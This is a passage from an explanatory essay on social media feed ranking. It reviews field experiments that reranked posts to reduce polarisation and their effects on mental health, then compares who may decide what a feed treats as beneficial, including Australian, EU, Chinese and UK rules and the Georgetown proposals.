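These results count against the idea that engagement ranking was quickly increasing polarisation. They are weaker evidence about feeds designed to do good, because none of the changes selected posts by how they treated the other side. A post by a political opponent may be a thoughtful argument or an insult, and trials that showed people more of their opponents' posts have found both decreases and increases in polarisation.

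### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) chose posts by their content instead. They ran the study on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help, by asking participants to install a browser extension that changed their "For You" feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

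1. The extension intercepted the posts that X had chosen and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. The server picked out political posts, including ones about news and social issues.
3. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.
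4. For some participants, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

Each change had its own control group. After three days of normal use, the reranking ran for a week, and 1,256 people completed the study. The table shows how each treated group differed from its controls, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
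| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree rise runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, so chance is a less likely explanation. The differences in anger and sadness had faded by the survey after the study.

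Moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91%, while adding hostile posts raised exposure by only 23%, yet the two changes shifted feelings by similar amounts. The study was small and its intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably, so the similarity may be due to chance.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and concluded that any effect would be small, but their study was too small to rule out a large one. People reshared 0.46% of posts when the server moved hostile ones down, compared with 0.74% in the control group. When it added hostile posts, they reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. Differences that large would matter to a platform if they were real.

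### Five rankers on three platforms

A much larger experiment compared five ranking algorithms, or rankers, on Facebook, X and Reddit. Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind MySky, conceived it as a contest, and the team reported the first results in March 2026. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the experiment as the first direct comparison of several alternative algorithms on several platforms.

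The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to a control group or to one of the rankers. When a participant opened a feed, a browser extension sent roughly the first 50 posts to the team's server, which returned an altered list after half a second. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so slower loading can't explain any differences.

| Ranker | What it did |
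| --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by how constructive they were |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for divisive or toxic language |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that average Republicans and Democrats should both value |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with politically surprising posts |
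| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The two bridging rankers used Jigsaw's classifiers. Uprank Bridging averaged the scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team left out nuance after finding that its classifier mostly responded to a comment's length. The version that also demoted posts used this formula:

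score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Persuasion here means fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating and similar rhetoric. Toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

Diverse Approval had the same aim as Community Notes, but it used a language model to predict what each party's supporters would value rather than using their ratings. The team did not systematically check those predictions. Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as a well-known liberal doubting the case for immigration, or news that Texas was producing more solar power than California. Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, then matched them to topics the user had already seen.

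The experiment lasted six months, but participants had used an altered feed for only about three or four months by the final survey in January 2025. The bridging rankers started in early September 2024 and the others in October.

### Average effects

The next table combines all five rankers. Effects are in standard deviations, and the last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Effect | Interval |
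| --- | --- | --- |
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | +0.005 to +0.119 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |

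The fall in polarisation is very small. It would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5. Taken alone, this result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. It is less certain than the result for the whole index, which also includes how comfortable people were with having friends from each party.

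The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team notes that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a 1.5-degree reduction undoes around two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the gap has widened slowly over four decades. One-off treatments, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees, but their effects wear off, whereas a platform can keep a ranking change in place indefinitely.

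The team also compares its 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier study measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, roughly half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards opponents probably rose by less than one degree.

Participants reported whether, in the previous two weeks on each platform, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen something bad for the world. The combined score for these experiences fell slightly more than polarisation did, with more statistical certainty.

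The interval for the well-being result is narrow enough that the Challenge could probably have detected an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations, the size found in the 2020 study of people who left Facebook for six weeks, though the two studies used different questionnaires. The test of news knowledge, in which participants judged whether five recent headlines were true, was much less sensitive. Its interval includes both a modest gain and a modest loss.

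### How the rankers compared

The polarisation and experience columns below are in standard deviations, and the rest are in minutes a day. A dagger marks effects that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05).

| Ranker | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
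| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, but only two are clearly different from zero. A strict correction for testing five rankers would leave even those two near the threshold for statistical significance. The experiment also can't establish that any ranker reduced polarisation more than another.

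The fall in reported experiences came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added unfamiliar posts to people's feeds, and the team suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, or that the new posts displaced ones people valued. But Diverse Approval also replaced posts and had no clear effect on experiences. The team had not tested its rankers on users beforehand, so some of the harm may come from faults that a company would have fixed.

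Challenging Stereotypes also shows that more engagement doesn't always mean more benefit. Its users liked, shared and commented about 0.6 more times a day, on an average of about six, but reported worse experiences.

The published averages for time spent are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. They seem to cover only the two bridging rankers, since they almost exactly match those rankers' combined estimates, while a simple average of all five rankers gives −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13. The likely reason is that the statistical model gave the control group the bridging rankers' September start date, which left no control group for the October rankers. The separate estimates in the table don't have this problem.

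Those estimates partly support the team's claim that a platform can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. The two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation hardly changed total time across the three platforms. But both reduced desktop time on Facebook by about 7%, and extra time on X does not offset that loss for Meta. Nobody has explained why the platforms differed.

### Differences between groups

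Polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026 standard deviations) and other participants (0.032), so the rankers are unlikely to have worked by favouring one party. Results were also similar for men and women, and for white participants and those from other ethnic groups.

Other outcomes varied more between groups. Experiences worsened by 0.050 among Democrats and by 0.015 among other participants. News knowledge rose slightly among Democrats but fell by 0.147 among other participants, so some people may have had a real loss even though the average change was about zero. Trust in others rose by 0.107 among participants who weren't white and by 0.040 among white participants.

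The researchers compared three pairs of groups on eight outcomes, which makes 24 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, but they found seven. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but it is hard to know which.

Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the estimated fall in polarisation was 0.015, about half the overall figure and not clearly different from zero. Much of the effect may have occurred on X, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this.

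### Hiding toxic posts altogether

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger change on the same three platforms. Some of the researchers had also worked on the Challenge. The study's browser extension hid posts and comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33, meaning that an estimated third or more of raters would call them toxic. For half of the treated users, it also hid posts that portrayed opponents as inferior or as outsiders.

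The researchers used two control groups, one that saw every post and one that lost a similar number of posts chosen at random. The random group matters because removing posts might upset people whatever the posts contained.

The filter reduced toxic material to 0.05% of what the treated group saw, compared with 7.75% for the control groups. After six weeks, however, the treated group's mental health was worse than that of the controls.

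| Outcome | Effect of the filter |
| --- | --- |
| Combined symptoms of anxiety and depression | +0.15 standard deviations |
| Anxiety, on a 21-point scale | +0.7 points |
| Depression, on a 27-point scale | +1.0 points |
| Share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |

Before the experiment, about 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms, so a rise of 12 points is large. The questionnaires screen for anxiety and depression but do not diagnose them.

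Hiding random posts had no clear effect, which suggests that the filter's effect came from hiding toxic posts in particular. The result was similar during an election campaign in 2024 and outside one in 2025. Participants with the filter were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience, so they were probably not reacting to the idea of being censored.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people feel cut off. A rude comment from a friend still shows that the friend is there and cares about the subject. The estimated harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by personal acquaintances, and close to zero for heavy Reddit users, who mostly follow topics. Toxic political posts that clearly favoured one party usually favoured the user's own, so the filter often hid posts by people who were angry on the user's behalf.

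Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing that the filter had worsened mental health in the first wave, and they accidentally left out one of the three questions they had planned. The estimate comes from about 170 people, and adding later answers from the first wave reduces it to 0.21.

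The main result also comes from a fairly small sample. The researchers planned to enrol about 2,578 people but enrolled 1,394, and their analysis covers 664. Treated and control participants dropped out at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. Still, small studies that find a clear effect tend to overestimate its size.

Another reason for caution is that the Challenge's ranker that demoted toxic posts had almost no effect on well-being, and the 95% interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. This result and the filter's may both be right. The ranker moved toxic posts lower among the first 50, where a user could still find them, while the filter removed them entirely. The Challenge also measured how often people felt cheerful, calm and rested, not whether they had symptoms of anxiety or depression.

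Demotion may therefore be safer for users than removal, but no experiment has compared the two directly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, and filtering posts by friends more lightly than posts by public figures. They also stress that they measured effects only on viewers, not on the people whom toxic posts attack or on offline violence, so their results do not justify abandoning moderation.

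### Promotion or demotion

The two bridging rankers offer the closest comparison between promotion and demotion. One promoted constructive posts and reduced polarisation by 0.015 standard deviations. The other also penalised divisive and toxic posts and reduced polarisation by 0.042, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

When a ranker only reorders a fixed list, each post that moves up pushes others down, so both versions promote some posts and demote others. They differ in what happens to a post that is both constructive and hostile. Suppose the angry political clip, post B, contains a moving personal story and a well-argued point along with its insults. Post A, the back exercise, is polite but has little to do with bridging. (The scores are invented.)

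| Post | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Score with promotion only | Score with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, physiotherapy exercise | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, angry political clip | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The clip ranks first when reranking only promotes content, because its insults don't lower its score. Adding penalties takes 0.3 off that score for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, which puts the exercise first.

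The study on X gives better evidence that demotion can work, since the only change to one group's feeds was to move hostile posts down, and this made people warmer towards their opponents. Promotion can apparently work too. Add News penalised no posts, yet it had the largest estimated effect on polarisation of the five. But it brought in posts people would not otherwise have seen, whereas Uprank Bridging could only choose among posts the platform had already selected. If a feed contains few constructive posts about politics, sorting by compassion may mostly promote posts such as birthday messages, which are unlikely to change how people view the other party.

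Add News reduced polarisation without measurably improving news knowledge, so it may not have worked by teaching people more facts. It may instead have worked by pushing partisan posts further down the feed. Researchers could test this by inserting the same number of posts on neutral subjects, such as gardening, and measuring whether polarisation falls just as much.

### From volunteers' browsers to a whole platform

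All three browser experiments changed feeds only on computers. Participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, where most people mainly use social media. The measured effects, including any harm to mental health, are therefore probably smaller than they would be if a platform changed the feed on every device.

The participants were unusual in other ways. The Challenge screened more than 250,000 people to find its 9,386 participants, who had to spend at least 30% of their social media time on a computer and be willing to let researchers monitor their use. Only 3,739 completed the final survey. The study on X accepted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. People with little interest in politics might respond less to either kind of change.

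Both polarisation experiments took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when feeds held more political posts than usual and people felt strongly about them. Reranking might have less effect in a politically quieter year because there would be less hostility to demote. Countries with several parties, or where the main division is religious or ethnic, would need different definitions of an opponent.

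Pooling the five rankers gave the Challenge enough participants to detect a small average effect. But a platform would have to pick one ranker, and the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the group.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects a larger effect if a whole platform changed its feed, because people who are less polarised share less polarising material, which would improve their friends' feeds. But creators would respond too, either by posting more constructively or by gaming the score, so the experiments can't establish whether a full launch would do more good or less.

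### Whether less polarisation benefits the user

Suppose our user with the sore back gets the Add News feed. After three months she feels slightly warmer towards her political opponents and slightly cooler towards her own party, and she reports worse experiences online. Comparing 0.044 with 0.068 doesn't show that she has lost more than she gained. Each effect is measured in standard deviations on a different set of questions, and we have no basis for treating a standard deviation of polarisation as worth the same as one of experience.

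By a hedonist's standard, the user seems to be worse off, because her experiences online are less pleasant and the Challenge found no gain in well-being to make up for it. She might still prefer the new feed on reflection if she dislikes how much she has come to resent half her neighbours. No survey question covered whether participants would accept a slightly worse feed in exchange for feeling less hostile, so we don't know how many would.

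The strongest argument for the change is that it benefits other people. Someone who feels less hostile may be a kinder colleague or a fairer juror, and the people they deal with benefit without having to read the extra news. But the Challenge found no increase in empathy with the other party and no decrease in support for partisan violence, the two outcomes most relevant to this argument. Political scientists also disagree about whether reducing affective polarisation protects democracy. The rise in trust is more encouraging, although the researchers had listed it only as a secondary outcome.

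Warmer feelings aren't always an improvement, either. If a ranker that penalises outrage hid accurate news of the hospital vote from our user, her lack of anger could count as a success on the thermometer.

A platform may not have to choose between lower polarisation and better experiences. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation about as much as Add News, and its estimated effect on experiences was only −0.016. The interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.02, so the ranker could still have made people's experiences somewhat worse. It is the most promising of the five to test again, this time on phones and with users asked whether they want to keep it.

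## Who may decide what is beneficial

Somebody has to decide whether a ranker like Add News, which reduced hostility but worsened people's experiences online, is worth using. That could be the company, each user, outside experts, a panel of ordinary people or the state.

### The charge of paternalism

Adults are entitled to waste an evening, and interfering with people's choices for their own good is paternalism. A feed ranked by benefit is open to that charge whenever it shows someone a back exercise instead of the angry clip they would have clicked on, because somebody else thinks the exercise is better for them.

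The usual reply is that engagement ranking also reflects a choice of values. X's employees decided that a predicted reply should count about ten times as much as a predicted like. Moehring and colleagues give another example. In 2018, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described company research showing that the closer a post came to breaking the rules, the more people engaged with it, even if they later said they disliked it. Zuckerberg called this a natural pattern. Moehring and colleagues disagree, because ranking rewards certain reactions and creators then write posts to provoke them.

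No ranking is neutral, but one can override people's judgement more than another. If a score predicts whether a user will be glad next month that she saw a post, it follows her own judgement. A score that favours health because a committee values health replaces her judgement with the committee's, so it is much more open to the charge of paternalism. Demoting a false accusation against a nurse isn't paternalism, because it protects the nurse rather than the viewer, though people may object to it on grounds of free speech.

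How easily a user can refuse also matters. Every feed needs a default setting, and Meta's figures on hidden like counts showed how strongly the default affects what people end up with. A default therefore imposes mildly on people who know about the setting and much more on those who don't.

### The company and the user

The best argument for letting the company decide is that it can act on what it learns. It sees billions of reactions, can survey users about particular posts, and can quickly test a new ranking weight on a random group of users. However, it earns money from attention, and Moehring and colleagues point out that investors reward quarter-on-quarter growth. Its experiments correct mistakes only in the outcomes it chooses to measure. Users can leave, but they lose their connections to friends on the platform.

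Social media companies often defend engagement ranking by pointing to what users do. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports their claim that people say they prefer a feed without algorithmic ranking but engage less when they get one. Hutchinson asks whether less engagement is bad, since it may be what someone wanted if they hoped to spend less time scrolling.

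A user knows her own goals better than the company does and has no incentive to misjudge what is good for her. If she chooses badly, she can change the setting the same day. But she can't tell whether an exercise is safe for her spine, and her choices may harm other people. Feed controls can also fail to work. Moehring and colleagues cite research finding that few people used them and that those who did often saw little or no change in their feeds.

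Users could also choose who ranks for them. The Australian research centre ADM+S argues that policymakers should ask why a few companies control ranking, and should encourage open systems that separate a social network from the software that orders its posts. On such a network, a user could switch to a ranker run by a library or a patients' charity without losing her contacts. She would still have to trust that ranker, but she could replace it more easily than one built into the network.

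### Experts and panels

Outside experts are the best judges of some factual questions, such as whether an exercise could injure someone with a fracture. Other experts can check their work and publish corrections, though this may take years. Experts also have their own interests, so a professional body of physiotherapists might sincerely overrate videos that recommend seeing a physiotherapist. Nor does a physiotherapy degree help them decide how much enjoyment a user should give up for better advice.

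A representative panel is better suited to that sort of question. An organiser picks people by lot so that the panel matches the population, gives them time and evidence, and asks them to agree on recommendations for everyone's feeds. Most panel members have little to gain from the result, and they can question experts before deciding.

Panels are small, so they can miss minority groups. A panel of 100 people picked at random has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and a 90% chance of including nobody with a spinal condition that affects one person in a thousand. If the panel votes 60 to 40, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population that would vote with the majority after the same discussion is about 50% to 70%. A second panel can correct the first, but only if somebody pays for it. Whoever writes the question and chooses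 the witnesses can also influence the answer, and a company that commissions a panel may be free to ignore its conclusions.

These candidates could share the work. Experts could judge whether exercise videos meet a safety standard, a panel could decide how strictly to apply it, and users could adjust everything above that minimum. An outsider could then check each decision separately if the experts published their evidence and the panel published its reasons.

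### Designing the objective with the people it affects

Panels usually answer a question someone else wrote. *Recommending With, Not For* argues that users, creators and others affected by a recommender should help design it from the start.

According to the paper, designers at companies normally spot an opportunity, test their idea on existing data, perhaps show it to a few people, and then run a live experiment. Users can show which of two versions they prefer, but they can't propose a third or object to how the company defines success. The values in the system are therefore mostly those the designers thought of.

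Designers can use participatory design to decide what is beneficial together with the people a feed affects. The approach began in Scandinavia, where early projects worked with trade unions to give workers influence over workplace technology. For a feed of exercise videos, designers might work with patients, physiotherapists and small clinics, who know things that click data doesn't contain. Patients might ask for a score that rewards videos for explaining when to stop, and clinics might point out that a rule based on follower numbers would shut them out.

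Participants also have their own interests. Clinics would like more viewers, and people with time for workshops may differ from those without it. Participation doesn't guarantee power either. According to the paper, the leader of a traditional project could shape the values and choose the team, while ordinary participants had influence mainly through trying out prototypes. An outsider could judge how much power participants had if the company published each proposal, what it decided and why.

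### Australia's choice of feed

The strongest argument for involving the state is that it can make rules for every platform and protect people who never use one. Voters can remove a government, and courts can strike down its rules. But governments also benefit when people don't see criticism of them. A health minister who wants to close a hospital, for example, has an interest in how feeds rank angry posts about the closure.

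Australia legislated on feeds when Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let those over 16 choose a default feed that either includes personalised recommendations or shows the friends and creators they follow. Some early coverage wrongly described the plan as a switch to chronological defaults.

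GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the second option specifies which accounts supply the posts but not their order. As described, it would let a platform rank friends' posts by predicted comments. The vote gave the communications minister power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work, and the government has consulted on those rules. The wider duty takes effect after a 12-month transition, so users don't have a new button yet.

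*Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to stay off until a user asked for them. A commentary in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* argues that a safer default, and limits on what ranking systems may pursue, matter far more than an opt-out button. The government's September announcement did not specify what users will see if they ignore the notification. Many people keep default settings, so this could affect more feeds than the opt-out itself.

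*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the American government's September complaint about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that Australians would decide what they see, rather than somebody in the United States. His answer is fair as far as the choice of feed is concerned, because the Australian rule lets people keep personalised recommendations. This also makes the rule hard to call paternalistic.

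Other parts of the law do judge content. Platforms must protect under-18s from several kinds of material, including posts that encourage eating disorders, glorify dangerous stunts or promote hostile ideas about women. Rintoul's *Social media laws* adds that the minister can designate harmful features. The law therefore identifies some of what is bad for young people but does not define what is good for them. The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced in October, exempted professional news and entertainment.

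GeekRadar puts the maximum penalty at A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, reports that a deal between Labor and the Greens added a right for individuals to claim damages. Lawsuits can correct mistakes that a regulator misses, but they also push platforms towards hiding posts. Suppose a former patient's account of recovering from an eating disorder earns a platform 1 unit of revenue and has a one-in-fifty chance of costing it 100 in penalties. The expected penalty is 2, so the platform makes more money by hiding the post, although 49 in 50 such posts would incur no penalty. Australia's opposition similarly argued that the penalties could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech.

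Anyone can check whether the choice of feed works by selecting the feed of followed accounts and seeing whether it is still selected the next day. The ranking is harder to inspect. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, demand reports on a service's harms and its performance against set benchmarks. The Commissioner could publish these reports without confidential details and could order whole classes of services to publish their risk assessments. A report by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee also lists schemes for data access and "sock puppet identities", fake accounts that investigators can use to see what a feed recommends.

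### What European platforms must disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more procedural approach to ranking. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess things such as a person's interests.

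The act doesn't require this option to be the default. Moehring and colleagues report that platforms' chronological or unpersonalised feeds are often hard to find and that few people use them.

Their review of the disclosures found that companies listed the signals they used but mostly left out how much each one counted. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said that engagement counted most. Without the weights, readers could not tell from a statement like "we consider benefit" whether benefit counted too little to change the order of the three example posts or enough to reverse it. No company disclosed how it judged whether its recommender was succeeding.

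The European act's rules on systemic risk go further, requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to matters such as elections and fundamental rights, and to undergo independent audits. Auditors could therefore examine whether a ranking change harmed public debate, but the act does not list posts that platforms should promote. UTS (2026), an Australian university, expects the Australian duty to be narrower in practice than the European one, because the draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct.

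### Laws that name what to favour

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, specify what providers must promote. Article 6 requires them to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and, in a common English translation, to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Chinese officials use "positive energy" to mean uplifting material that fits the Communist Party's message. Under Article 11, providers must present content with mainstream values in prominent places such as opening screens and lists of popular searches.

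The same rules also require providers to publish the basic principles of their algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Providers able to influence public opinion must file details with the regulator. Users in China can therefore have a legal right to refuse profiling and still see officially favoured material on the opening screen. As the hospital example shows, a benefit score could treat accurate news that makes people angry at officials as the opposite of positive energy, and readers who never see that news can't complain that it is missing.

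European and British law favours certain content too, though mainly on television and streaming services. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires on-demand services such as Netflix to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and make those works prominent. It also allows member states to ensure the prominence of services "of general interest". Britain's Media Act 2024 requires designated smart-TV platforms to give public-service broadcasters' apps appropriate prominence. In July 2025 the British regulator, Ofcom, recommended that public-service content should be easy to find on YouTube too, and saw a strong case for legislation.

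The best argument for rules that give public-service broadcasters prominence is that news and education also benefit people who don't watch them, for example when their better-informed neighbours vote. These broadcasters also have published duties and regulators who hear complaints, which most creators do not. But the rules favour sources rather than individual reports, so a broadcaster's careless report gets prominence that a local nurse's careful report does not. Applying such a rule to a personalised feed would also require a measure of prominence, perhaps the share of users who see a public-service post among their first ten posts.

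| Rule | Procedure | Content it names | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia's digital duty of care | Choice of default feed, risk assessments | Harmful material, with extra rules for minors | Whether the chosen feed persists, and any published reports |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Disclosure of main parameters, an option without profiling | None | Which criteria the company lists, and whether the option exists |
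| China's 2022 algorithm rules | Published principles, a way to turn off personalisation | Favoured: "positive energy" and mainstream values | Whether the switch exists, and what appears on opening screens |
| EU audiovisual directive | Little that concerns ranking | Favoured: European works | The share of the catalogue |
| UK Media Act 2024 | Oversight by Ofcom | Favoured: public-service broadcasters' apps | Where an app appears on the screen |

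### The Georgetown proposals

Moehring and colleagues wanted rules that would improve feeds without letting a government choose the content. They wrote their main proposals with American law in mind, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the state can require. Courts have blocked several state laws on social media, and an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making companies disclose their policies on categories such as hate speech.

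In a late 2024 ruling on limits on algorithmic feeds for minors, a federal court in California distinguished the parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from functional parts, such as those that maximise time spent. If other courts follow this reasoning, American states may find it easier to regulate a feed designed to maximise watch time than one that expresses a company's idea of what is beneficial. This would protect both sincere and bad benefit scores from political interference.

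The group's proposals focus on long-term value to users, which it defines as what people want when they think ahead. Each company could choose how to measure this, but would have to disclose its approach in three areas.

**Disclosure.** Companies would publish the data and weights they use for ranking, how they measure long-term value, and the targets by which they judge the teams that build the recommender. The targets are the most revealing, since a company can announce a benefit score while paying its engineers to raise daily use. A company could also publish one set of targets and use another, so the group wants auditors to check.

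To protect trade secrets, companies would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls in. Outsiders could then see whether comments count for more than survey answers, but they could miss changes that matter. In the earlier formula, lowering the comment weight from 5 to 2 moves the angry clip from first place to second, but the published quartile would stay the same because comments would still have the largest weight.

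Platforms would offer several recommenders, at least one designed for long-term value, and would have to honour users' requests to see or block certain kinds of content. Minors would get the long-term version by default, or an unpersonalised feed if the platform didn't know enough about what benefits them. Outside the United States, the group would extend the long-term default to everyone.

The group opposes making a chronological feed the only alternative to engagement ranking. Chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly, and if users find these feeds poor and switch back, the company can claim that people prefer engagement ranking.

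Under long-term measurement, companies would continuously exempt a random group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, compare them with everyone else, and publish the audited results. This would expose changes that raise clicks for two weeks but leave people less satisfied by the end of the year. But a platform may make hundreds of changes in that time, and the comparison shows only their combined effect, so a change that raises satisfaction can hide one that lowers it.

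Minnesota passed a law with some of these features in 2024. It requires platforms to disclose how they weigh content quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, and to report experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects.

All these disclosures depend on what a company measures, and a company can choose survey questions that make its feed look good. Regulators in Britain and Australia already run their own surveys of people's experiences online, which need no company data. Platforms don't write the questions in these surveys, but the surveys can't establish that ranking caused a difference between two platforms.
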